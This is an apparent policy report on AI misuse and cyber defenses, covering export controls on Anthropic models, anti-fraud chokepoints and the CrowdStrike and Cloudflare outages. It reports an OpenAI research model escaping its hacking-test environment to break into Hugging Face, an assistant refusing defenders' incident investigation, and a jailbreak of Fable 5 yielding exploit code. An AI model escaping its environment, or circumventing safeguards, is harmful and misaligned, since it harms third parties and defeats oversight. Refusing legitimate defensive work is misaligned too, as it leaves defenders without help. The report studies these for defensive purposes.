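On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a license. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

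In the table, the time of the order comes from Anthropic's statement. The next three times come from public status notices recorded in IsDown (2026), IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) and Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the order | 0 |
| June 13, 00:50 | Anthropic announces that it has suspended both models | 3 h 29 min |
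| June 13, 01:26 | Amazon's cloud business announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
| June 13, 03:04 | Notion, a note-taking service, reports that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again | 14 days |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | 18 days |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 19 days |

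The government also decided quickly, issuing the order three days after the models' release. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies did not review it first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, told Congress that the law didn't require a review.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's protections. Anthropic says the method got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. It also says that much weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic wanted its product back, but the comparison strongly supports its case. Kimi K2.7 belongs to a Chinese family of open-weight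 models, so an attacker could have had the same help throughout the 19 days. The government may have feared that the method would unlock more, but its letter gave no details.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that certain exports now need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly uses these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one to cut off every foreign national.

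Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

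Neither legal ground clearly covers what the department did. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the software itself. Congress was also considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests BIS didn't already have that power. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

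Because Anthropic's other models stayed available, the withdrawal left many users with a weaker model rather than none. Notion, for instance, moved customers' automated agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. But nobody had time to test the replacement. The law firm Steptoe advised professionals not to rely on a single model for critical work, and said that international firms might one day have to decide which staff can use a tool based on their citizenship.

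The withdrawal also cut off organizations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws. The first exemption came two weeks later and covered US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for access when Fable 5 returned. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

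Switching a model off is fast because it requires no judgment about individual users. Restoring it took more than a hundred times as long as switching it off, because Anthropic had to train a better classifier and convince the government that it worked. Part of the problem was that AI companies and governments had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a scoring system based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low, at least on the first criterion.

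### Defenders whose work the filters refuse

Security staff examine malware, reproduce exploits and reconstruct attackers' commands, work that can look exactly like an attack to a filter. *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have*, by Milner and Weinberger, describes a break-in by an AI agent at Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models. The company's staff asked an AI assistant to help investigate, but it refused because the evidence looked too much like instructions for hacking. The intruder turned out to be one of OpenAI's research models, which had left the environment for a test of its hacking abilities.

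Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own servers and reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions within hours, work that might have taken days by hand. The company now recommends having such a model vetted and ready before an incident. Milner and Weinberger work for a security company, and one case isn't enough to tell how often refusals delay defenders. The example is still a good one, because the maker of an open-weight model can't withdraw it, which makes the model reliable for defenders as well as dangerous when attackers use it.

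AI companies' main answer is trusted access, in which they vet defenders and then give them models with fewer restrictions. Access to Mythos 5 is the strictest, limited to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, is open to more people. Individual defenders can join by verifying their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. In June, OpenAI initially limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, DW reports.

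These programs reduce unnecessary refusals, but an identity check can't prove what someone intends, and an attacker might steal a vetted user's account. Defenders also have to apply before they need the help, so trusted access has some of the weaknesses of an endpoint defense. A bank with a security department will probably enroll, while the school technician with the PaperCut server may not know the program exists.

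### Customer checks at cloud companies

A cloud company rents out computers, including the chips that run AI models. It knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, and it can close a suspicious account quickly. But it doesn't normally monitor what customers do with the computers, so it relies mainly on checking customers before renting to them.

US chip controls have started to require such checks. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, when someone applies to export certain advanced chips, the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. The applicant must also list remote users that are located, or have parent companies, in China, Russia and several other countries.

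The November 2026 rule goes further. For years, US law restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way. Since November 19, suppliers have needed a license to provide advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know the data center will give "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

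Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so around 760 H100s reach the threshold. The rule combines the chips in data centers that work as one system, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. It also applies if a data center takes on such customers after buying the chips.

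Data centers that already served these customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US.

The rule's most likely effect is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train large models abroad. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule (summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). But it also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have already reached China. It expects that Chinese labs may train their models at home on such chips and run the finished models in overseas data centers.

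The rule does almost nothing against an ordinary criminal. Many open-weight models run on a single server with eight chips, about 1% of the threshold, and the rule doesn't restrict customers from most countries. A criminal who owns a suitable server doesn't need a cloud company either. The controls could help indirectly if they slow the Chinese labs that publish many of the best open-weight models, but they have no effect on models that are already public.

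### Models that nobody can recall

Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can publish a safer version but can't make anyone use it. Users can also retrain their copies to stop refusing dangerous requests. In October 2025, Schneier's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* mentioned Villager, a tool from a Chinese company that used a DeepSeek model to automate entire attacks. Less than a year later, the PaperCut attacker also used a DeepSeek model.

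Even effective filters at Anthropic or OpenAI don't cover attacks that use open-weight models, but they can keep the newest abilities away from most attackers until those models catch up. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A few months later, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the difference between these estimates shows how much they depend on the method.

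Both estimates are about a year old, and they measure general ability, not skill at hacking or biology. Some companies also keep their strongest models private for a time, so the gap between the best existing models and the best ones anyone can download is longer than a comparison of released models suggests. Three to seven months is therefore a reasonable starting point for planning, but the gap could be shorter.

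### Preparing during the gap

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that this gap is best used to prepare. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

Toner objects that although building the best model costs more each year, the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming computer in a couple of years. Chip controls can therefore limit who builds the most advanced models, but they can't permanently keep a given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from spreading.

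Nuclear controls don't face this problem, because a bomb still needs enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine the required amount shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Governments would then have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, and would still fail. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute says that even nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and sometimes military force.

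But doing nothing leaves the danger in place. Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". Defenders know roughly what is coming during this period and could use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest AI into security software, screen DNA orders or stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that controlling how AI spreads becomes less practical as more companies develop it.

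Toner accepts some restrictions. Keeping new models private for some months lengthens the buffer, and so does forecasting a dangerous ability before it arrives. On this view, filters and staged access are worth having if defenders use the time, even though attackers will eventually get around them.

The formula for endpoint defenses shows how useful the time is. The table is illustrative and assumes that owners can start protecting themselves on the day the new ability appears, that all of them eventually do, and that attackers get the ability when the gap ends.

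| Time for half of the remaining owners to act | Still exposed after a 90-day gap | Still exposed after a 180-day gap |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 25% | 6.25% |
| 180 days | 71% | 50% |
| 640 days | 91% | 82% |

With a 180-day gap, the exposed share halves four times, to 6.25%, if the half-life is 45 days, but only once, to 50%, if it is 180 days. The last row uses roughly the pace at which people's web connections have moved to post-quantum key agreement since April 2026. The formula depends only on the ratio of the gap to the half-life, so doubling the gap protects as many owners as getting them to act twice as fast.

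The assumptions are generous. If 9% of owners never act, as in Qualys' patching records, the 6.25% becomes about 15%. Owners also can't patch until someone has found the flaws and written the patches. If that takes the first 90 days of a 180-day gap, the 90-day column gives the results.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several threats could also arrive together, and defenders would have to divide the same experts and money among them. The weaknesses in current cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret could be hard to fix in time. If an open-weight model found them six months from now, browser makers could have shipped several updates by then, but most shops would still be using the same payment terminals.

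## AI-written scams and cloned voices: banks, phone companies and mail providers

Open-weight models can write a convincing email or copy a voice, so controls at AI companies stop only some scammers. But a scammer has to contact the victim, persuade them, and move the money out of reach, and AI mainly helps with persuasion. Contacting people usually requires a mail provider, phone company or social network, and moving money usually requires a bank, card network or cryptocurrency exchange.

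A rough formula shows why those companies matter:

money stolen = attempts × share delivered × share persuaded × share of payments that go through × average payment.

In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails, which try to get people to click a harmful link, to 101 volunteers. Of the recipients, 12% clicked the link in ordinary phishing emails, while 54% clicked when an AI system had researched and written the email by itself. Defenders could offset that rise by blocking 78% of the messages or payments that used to get through. Emails by human experts also had a 54% click rate, so AI's advantage over a skilled scammer was mostly its lower cost, which allows more attempts. Clicking a link is also only an early step toward sending a scammer money.

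Official figures on AI-assisted fraud are new and patchy. In its report on internet crime in 2025, the FBI counted more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $893 million, roughly 4% of all reported losses. The true share is probably higher, because someone fooled by a cloned voice may never learn it was cloned.

### Following spam to the bank

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) is the most thorough study of a chokepoint in this kind of business, though it predates modern AI. It examined spam that advertised medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Over three months in 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, visited the sites automatically, and recorded who had registered and hosted them. They identified the sales organization behind each site, then placed more than 100 orders to see where the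 money went.

One email advertising Viagra led to a site with a Russian domain name, a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later, the pills arrived from India.

The researchers obtained bank details for 76 purchases, which went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by the amount of spam. That figure assumes each organization used the same bank for all its sites. The researchers' repeat orders supported this assumption, with two small exceptions.

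Domain registration was fairly concentrated too, with one Russian company registering almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar and rent a server for $30 a month. A merchant account, which lets a shop take card payments, took days or weeks to obtain. Even middlemen who accepted risky shops needed at least five days, and they held back part of the shop's income in case of trouble. The banks were a good chokepoint because they were few and sellers found them hard to replace.

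### What happened when the accounts closed

In 2011, brand owners and card networks began closing these accounts. A brand owner would buy something from a site, and the card network would trace the payment to the seller's bank and threaten it with fines. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales organizations for two years and found that, in all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

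The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from the same organization.

| Next purchase after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks, which could cost them more than $1 million in withheld income, but barely raised the share of sellers who quit. The exception was the software trade, where one manufacturer had pursued every seller and each new account they opened. After complaints against 16 software accounts, no further purchase succeeded in 6 cases. The sample is small, but sellers also wrote on forums that the business was finished. Complaints against the larger and more profitable medicine trade were less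 systematic, and most of those sellers found another bank.

Some surviving sellers telephoned new customers or demanded identity documents to screen out investigators, although one marketer complained that only about 10% of orders then went through. Others stopped selling the products of companies that complained, or disguised medicine sales as groceries or cosmetics in the card records. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. By 2016, criminal payment processors were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers, according to McCoy (2016).

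Sellers could also switch to Bitcoin, but their customers might not follow. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked customer records of a service that attacked websites for a fee. After the service lost access to PayPal, customers who had paid through regulated companies were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

These results apply only partly to scams. Someone buying cheap pills will give up if paying is too much trouble, but a scammer can coach a frightened victim through every step of buying cryptocurrency. Scammers can also receive transfers in ordinary personal accounts, which they borrow, buy or open under false names. These accounts are spread over many more banks than merchant accounts and are much easier to replace.

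### Mail providers make senders identify themselves

Email was designed without a reliable way to check who sent a message, but three additions help. SPF lists the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, such as a bank's web address, and DKIM adds a digital signature. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the sender address the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner ask mail providers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

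In October 2023, Google announced that anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them, starting in February 2024. These senders would also have to offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below a limit. Yahoo backed the change (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*).

Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users then fell 65%, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* (2024) reports that Yahoo still had no results to share a year after the announcement.

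The fall comes to about 0.7 billion messages a day, which is small next to the nearly 15 billion unwanted ones Gmail was already blocking. The count also falls when a legitimate newsletter starts signing its mail, which doesn't stop any scams. Scam reports are a more relevant measure. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google credits several new features, so the sender rules can explain only part of that drop. Users also can't report scams they don't recognize, and AI makes scams harder to recognize.

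The rules let two companies push thousands of domain owners to act, but required very little of them. A DMARC policy that only monitors forged mail was enough, and dmarcian found that the vast majority of domains that adopted DMARC because of the rules still had such a policy. *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (Chenard, 2026) found that 58.1% of leading domains had a DMARC policy in August 2026. Of those, 64% asked providers to quarantine or reject mail that failed the check, which is about 37% of all the domains studied. Chenard runs a company that sells help with DMARC, but anyone can check the records.

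Google has tightened enforcement gradually. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes temporary limits on mail that breaks the rules, and DMARCguard quotes a notice that stricter enforcement, including permanent rejections, would begin in November 2025, 25 months after Google announced the rules. Even full enforcement would only stop criminals from forging a bank's exact address. They could still register a similar domain, sign their mail correctly and use AI to write it.

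### Phone calls with a signature

Phone companies in the United States use a comparable system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that puts a call on the network attaches a signature and a rating. An A rating means the company knows who the customer is and that they have the right to use the number, while B and C mean it knows less. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the rating to help decide whether to block the call or label it suspicious.

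Large carriers had to start signing calls in mid-2021. Five years later, only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from hundreds of phone companies. TNS puts the 2025 share among the largest carriers at 85%. Much of the gap comes from older equipment, because a call loses its signature when it crosses a network that doesn't use internet technology. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) (2025) says robocallers exploit this loss of signatures.

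A call's rating gives some indication of whether it is a robocall. TransNexus classed 1.6% of A-rated calls as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-rated ones. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave an A to 71% of those calls. Phone companies earn money from each call they carry, so some have little reason to rate calls strictly.

Even an accurate signature doesn't show whether the voice on a call is real. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice and appeared to come from a local political figure's number. Lingo Telecom had signed the calls with an A, the highest rating, and later agreed to pay $1 million to settle the case.

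A few phone companies seem to carry most of the illegal calls. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites an analysis by the company ZipDX in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls examined and 45 accounted for 90%. The FCC's database lists 10,872 providers. This concentration resembles that of the spam banks, but a dishonest phone company may find it easier than a bank would to return under a new name.

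In May 2026, the FCC proposed making each provider check the owners, addresses and legal history of the companies whose calls it accepts, and respond to evidence of illegal calls. This could make it more expensive for scam callers to return, much as having to find a new bank did for spammers. The new checks would take effect at least 12 months after the FCC publishes a final rule, but carriers can already refuse these calls. The FCC describes one provider, SK Teleco, whose partners kept carrying its scam calls despite repeated warnings.

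### Payee checks, delays and refunds

Banks get the last chance to stop a scam. In the UK, the largest banks introduced payee checks in 2020. Before a transfer, the customer's bank checks with the receiving bank that the name matches the account and warns the customer if it doesn't. This catches a scammer posing as the customer's builder, but not one who gives the account holder's real name and explains why it isn't the builder's. Since October 2024, UK banks have also been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay gives the victim time to talk to someone else, but it can also hold up a legitimate house purchase.

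The same month, refunds became mandatory for most victims of authorized push payment fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to stop scams. Refunds are limited to £85,000, and banks can deduct £100, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The UK is still the only country that requires such refunds, Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026.

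Victims have benefited. Banks refunded 88% of losses covered by the rules in the first year, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), and Burges Salmon's *APP fraud in the spotlight* says they rejected only 3% of claims for customer negligence. But the rules cover only transfers between UK accounts. Across all authorized fraud in 2025, banks returned £354.3 million, or 61% of losses, according to Neopay's *UK Finance Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

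It is less clear whether the rules reduced fraud. An independent evaluation found that losses fell by £73 million in the first year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). Yet FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026) reports that authorized fraud rose by about £92 million (19%) in 2025, to £576.4 million. The two findings can both be correct because the evaluation's year began in October 2024 and the 2025 total, from UK Finance, includes payments the rules don't cover. Criminals may also have moved to those payments.

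Investment fraud rose 40% and romance fraud 23%, while impersonation fraud fell 12%, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Voice cloning should help most with impersonation, so it evidently hadn't overwhelmed the banks' defenses in 2025. Payee checks and warnings probably work better against an urgent call from someone posing as a bank than against months of friendly conversation, which AI also makes easier to keep up.

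### Teaching people to recognize fakes

Training is the endpoint defense, since each person has to learn to spot a fake and then do it under pressure. In 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played recordings of real and cloned voices to volunteers. The volunteers thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The volunteers were listening for fakes, unlike a parent who hears a crying child on a bad line.

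Practice seems to make people only a little better at detecting fake speech. In a 2023 experiment by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, 529 listeners caught 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand improved their results only slightly. Voice cloning has improved since then.

Phishing training helped only slightly in one large workplace. Grant Ho and colleagues tested it on more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system over eight months, using ten simulated phishing campaigns. Employees who were trained fell for the messages less often than those who weren't, by an average of less than two percentage points. Many trained employees had closed the training page almost immediately.

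Advice that doesn't depend on spotting the fake is probably more useful. Someone who hangs up and calls the relative or bank back on a number they already have doesn't need to judge the voice. An employer can require this call before any large payment, so that the check doesn't depend on one worried employee remembering the advice. A family has to agree on calling back in advance and stick to it in an emergency.

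### Scams that get past the gatekeepers

UK Finance estimates that 66% of authorized fraud in the UK starts online and 17% through telecommunications, such as phone calls and texts, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK fraud losses reach four-year high*. A scammer can meet someone on a social network and then move the conversation to an encrypted messaging service, where the service's operator can't read it. The operator can still look for suspicious behavior, such as a new account that messages hundreds of strangers. WhatsApp banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centers in the first half of 2025, but the scammers can open new ones.

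UK Finance represents the banks, which now pay most of the refunds, and it wants stronger legal duties for social media companies. Its argument is reasonable despite that interest, because a platform that earns money from a fraudulent advertisement has less reason to remove it if someone else covers the loss.

When a scam victim pays in cryptocurrency, no bank handles the final transfer. Nobody can reverse a completed transfer the way a card company reverses a charge, although an exchange can freeze stolen money that reaches it. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. Many victims have to buy the cryptocurrency with money from a bank account, which gives the bank one chance to intervene. But if the victim sends the money to an exchange account in their own name, the payee check finds a match and the UK refund rules don't apply.

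The hardest transfers to stop are those the victim insists on making. The scammer may have told the victim that bank staff are part of the fraud, or coached them on what to say when the bank calls. Since July 2025, police in Singapore who believe someone is being scammed have been able to order banks to restrict that person's account, even if the person objects. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it. Because an order takes away people's control of their own money, the law treats it as a last resort. It helps only if a relative, bank or police officer notices the scam before the money has gone.

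## When the central defense fails, and who controls it

A web filter or security company can protect millions of people with one change, and a mistake in that change reaches them just as fast. CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025 both took many of their customers offline while trying to protect them. Both companies now release changes more carefully. Their failures revived an older argument about how much power a few companies should have over everyone's defenses.

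### CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. CrowdStrike updates it with new versions of the program and with detection settings, which describe suspicious behavior. New versions went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection settings skipped these stages and went to every customer at once. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the transcript of a September 2024 hearing, CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers says the company sent out 10 to 12 settings updates a day and didn't treat them as code.

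At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released settings for collecting data on possible new attack techniques. It withdrew them 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were off or disconnected then were unaffected. About 8.5 million others crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). But many of the crashed machines belonged to organizations that run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals canceled surgeries and some emergency call systems failed. One insurance company estimated the losses at $5.4 billion.

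CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of setting that had 21 fields, although the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier settings of this type accepted any value in the last field, as did the company's tests, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the July 19 settings required a specific value there, which made the program try to read past the end of its list. Because that part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole operating system.

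Withdrawing the settings didn't help machines that had already crashed, which Computer Weekly says crashed again before they could finish restarting. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, the remedy was to start each computer in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. Someone usually had to do this at the machine itself, so one central mistake created millions of separate repair jobs. Meyers told Congress that he had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer, and a congressman from Mississippi worried that rural offices might wait days for a technician. CrowdStrike introduced an automated method on July 22, and by July 29 about 99% of its Windows customers' machines were back online.

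### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike now sends detection settings to a small group first and checks for problems before each wider release. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that Falcon can detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode. Customers can also choose when each group of machines gets new settings, or lock a machine to one version. Meyers said the company can't override those choices, even for an urgent threat. A hospital that delays updates on its most important computers therefore also delays new protection for them.

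Microsoft now requires antivirus makers in its partner program to release updates gradually and monitor the results (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). It has also begun testing a way to run antivirus software outside the kernel, where a bug would crash only the antivirus program. CrowdStrike still considers kernel access necessary, because attackers who reach the kernel can hide from security software or disable it.

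Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes Quick Machine Recovery, which was released in August 2025. A computer that repeatedly fails to start enters a small recovery system, which can connect to the internet and install a fix from Microsoft. Microsoft could then centrally handle much of a repair like the one needed in July 2024. The feature is now on by default for Windows Pro computers that no organization manages, according to Windows IT Pro Blog. But Microsoft's *Windows Resiliency Initiative* says that administrators have to turn it on for the Enterprise edition, and CrowdStrike's update hurt large organizations most.

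The industry could have learned this earlier. Congressman Eric Swalwell noted at the hearing that the security company Symantec had crashed Windows computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates in stages, adding an automatic way to undo them, and moving code out of the kernel.

### Cloudflare, December 5, 2025

React is a popular toolkit for building websites. In early December 2025, developers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw that let an attacker run code on some React servers by sending a specially written request. Cloudflare added a filter rule to block such requests, but its filter inspected at most the first 128 kilobytes of each request's contents. Many React sites accept up to a megabyte, so an attacker might hide the harmful part beyond the portion the filter inspected.

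Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers were gradually raising the limit when they noticed that an internal tool for testing rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off, using a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. Turning it off exposed a bug that had been in Cloudflare's older software for years. After skipping the test rules, the software still looked for their results, found nothing and sent visitors an error instead of the page.

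The outage lasted 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. It hit sites that ran on the older software and used the company's main set of protective rules. Sites without those rules stayed up. Cyber Daily also reports that the change was part of the response to React2Shell.

Less than three weeks earlier, on November 18, a faulty update to Cloudflare's bot-detection system had also gone out everywhere at once, disrupting the company's network for about two hours and ten minutes. In *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing a third such outage, Cloudflare acknowledges that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". By then it was already releasing new software in stages, but like CrowdStrike, it had exempted changes to settings.

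By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished the planned reforms, described in its later *Code Orange* post. Most changes to settings now spread gradually, and an automatic system reverses them if errors increase. A server that receives settings it can't read keeps the old ones. In at least one part of the network, changes go to free customers first, so they help test the service for paying customers. This is a reasonable way to limit the financial damage, although a charity's free website may matter more to its users than a company's paid one.

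If a server has no usable settings, Cloudflare has to choose between letting traffic through unchecked and blocking it. A newspaper would probably rather stay online, but a clinic might rather make its records unreachable for half an hour than let unchecked traffic through to them. Cloudflare has suggested that customers may get to make this choice themselves for some services.

The reforms carried their own risks. Cloudflare (2026) describes an outage on February 20 that began with a faulty change to how the company removes customers' network addresses. The change was meant to replace a risky manual process with a safer automatic one.

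### False alarms

Cloudflare also had to stop applying the larger inspection limit to everyone by default. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, the larger limit caused a surge in false alarms, with existing rules blocking legitimate requests. The company restored the 128-kilobyte limit for its largest customers and let paying customers ask for the full megabyte. Free sites kept the larger limit, probably because they use far fewer rules.

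One likely reason is that a megabyte contains eight times as much text as 128 kilobytes, so there is more that could match a rule by accident. Suppose the rules wrongly match one in 1,000 harmless requests that are 128 kilobytes long. If each additional 128 kilobytes carries the same risk, they will wrongly match about eight in 1,000 harmless requests that are a megabyte long. Most requests are much shorter, but a site where people upload long documents could lose a noticeable number of uploads.

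Cloudflare can reduce false alarms by having a new rule log matches for a while before it blocks anything. The changelog shows many rules moving from "log" to "block" this way. The React2Shell rule blocked requests from the start because a trial would have given attackers more time. In an emergency, a company has to enforce a rule before it knows how many legitimate requests the rule will stop.

Central filters can also fail by letting attacks through. On October 9, 2025, researchers told Cloudflare about a way around its filter, and the company closed the gap on October 27.

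### The outage at the National Security Agency

Endpoint defenses fail too, but usually for one owner at a time. On November 17, 2026, the NSA's internal network for classified communications began to fail. The agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters and then closed the site to most employees by evening, according to *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). A source told Matishak that classified national security work continued.

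CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outage to patching flaws in PHP. The NSA cited "routine maintenance", according to ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, since routine maintenance includes installing patches. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the network appeared to be working again by November 20.

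Even the NSA, with all its expertise, lost an important network for days, so a small organization has good reason to fear a hurried patch. But the failure stayed inside the NSA. Thousands of owners who patch separately will make many more mistakes than one careful company, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

### Waiting an hour before a full release

A company can release an ordinary software update in stages over several days, but a defense against an attack already under way may have to reach everyone within hours. Suppose a security company protects 10 million computers, and one in 1,000 of its updates crashes every machine that installs it. The company can release an update to everyone at once, or to 1% of machines first and the rest an hour later. The table assumes that machines install updates immediately and that any fault shows up within the hour.

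| What happens | Release to everyone at once | Wait an hour at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The update is faulty | 10 million machines crash | 100,000 machines crash |
| The update is good, and attackers break into one unprotected machine in a million per hour | No extra break-ins | About 10 extra break-ins |
| The update is good, and attackers break into one unprotected machine in 100 per hour | No extra break-ins | 99,000 extra break-ins |

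Averaged over many updates, an immediate release crashes 10,000 machines and a staged release crashes 100, so waiting prevents 9,900 crashes per update. That is well worth 10 extra break-ins but not 99,000. If a crash and a break-in do equal harm, waiting is better as long as attackers break into fewer than one in 1,000 unprotected machines per hour.

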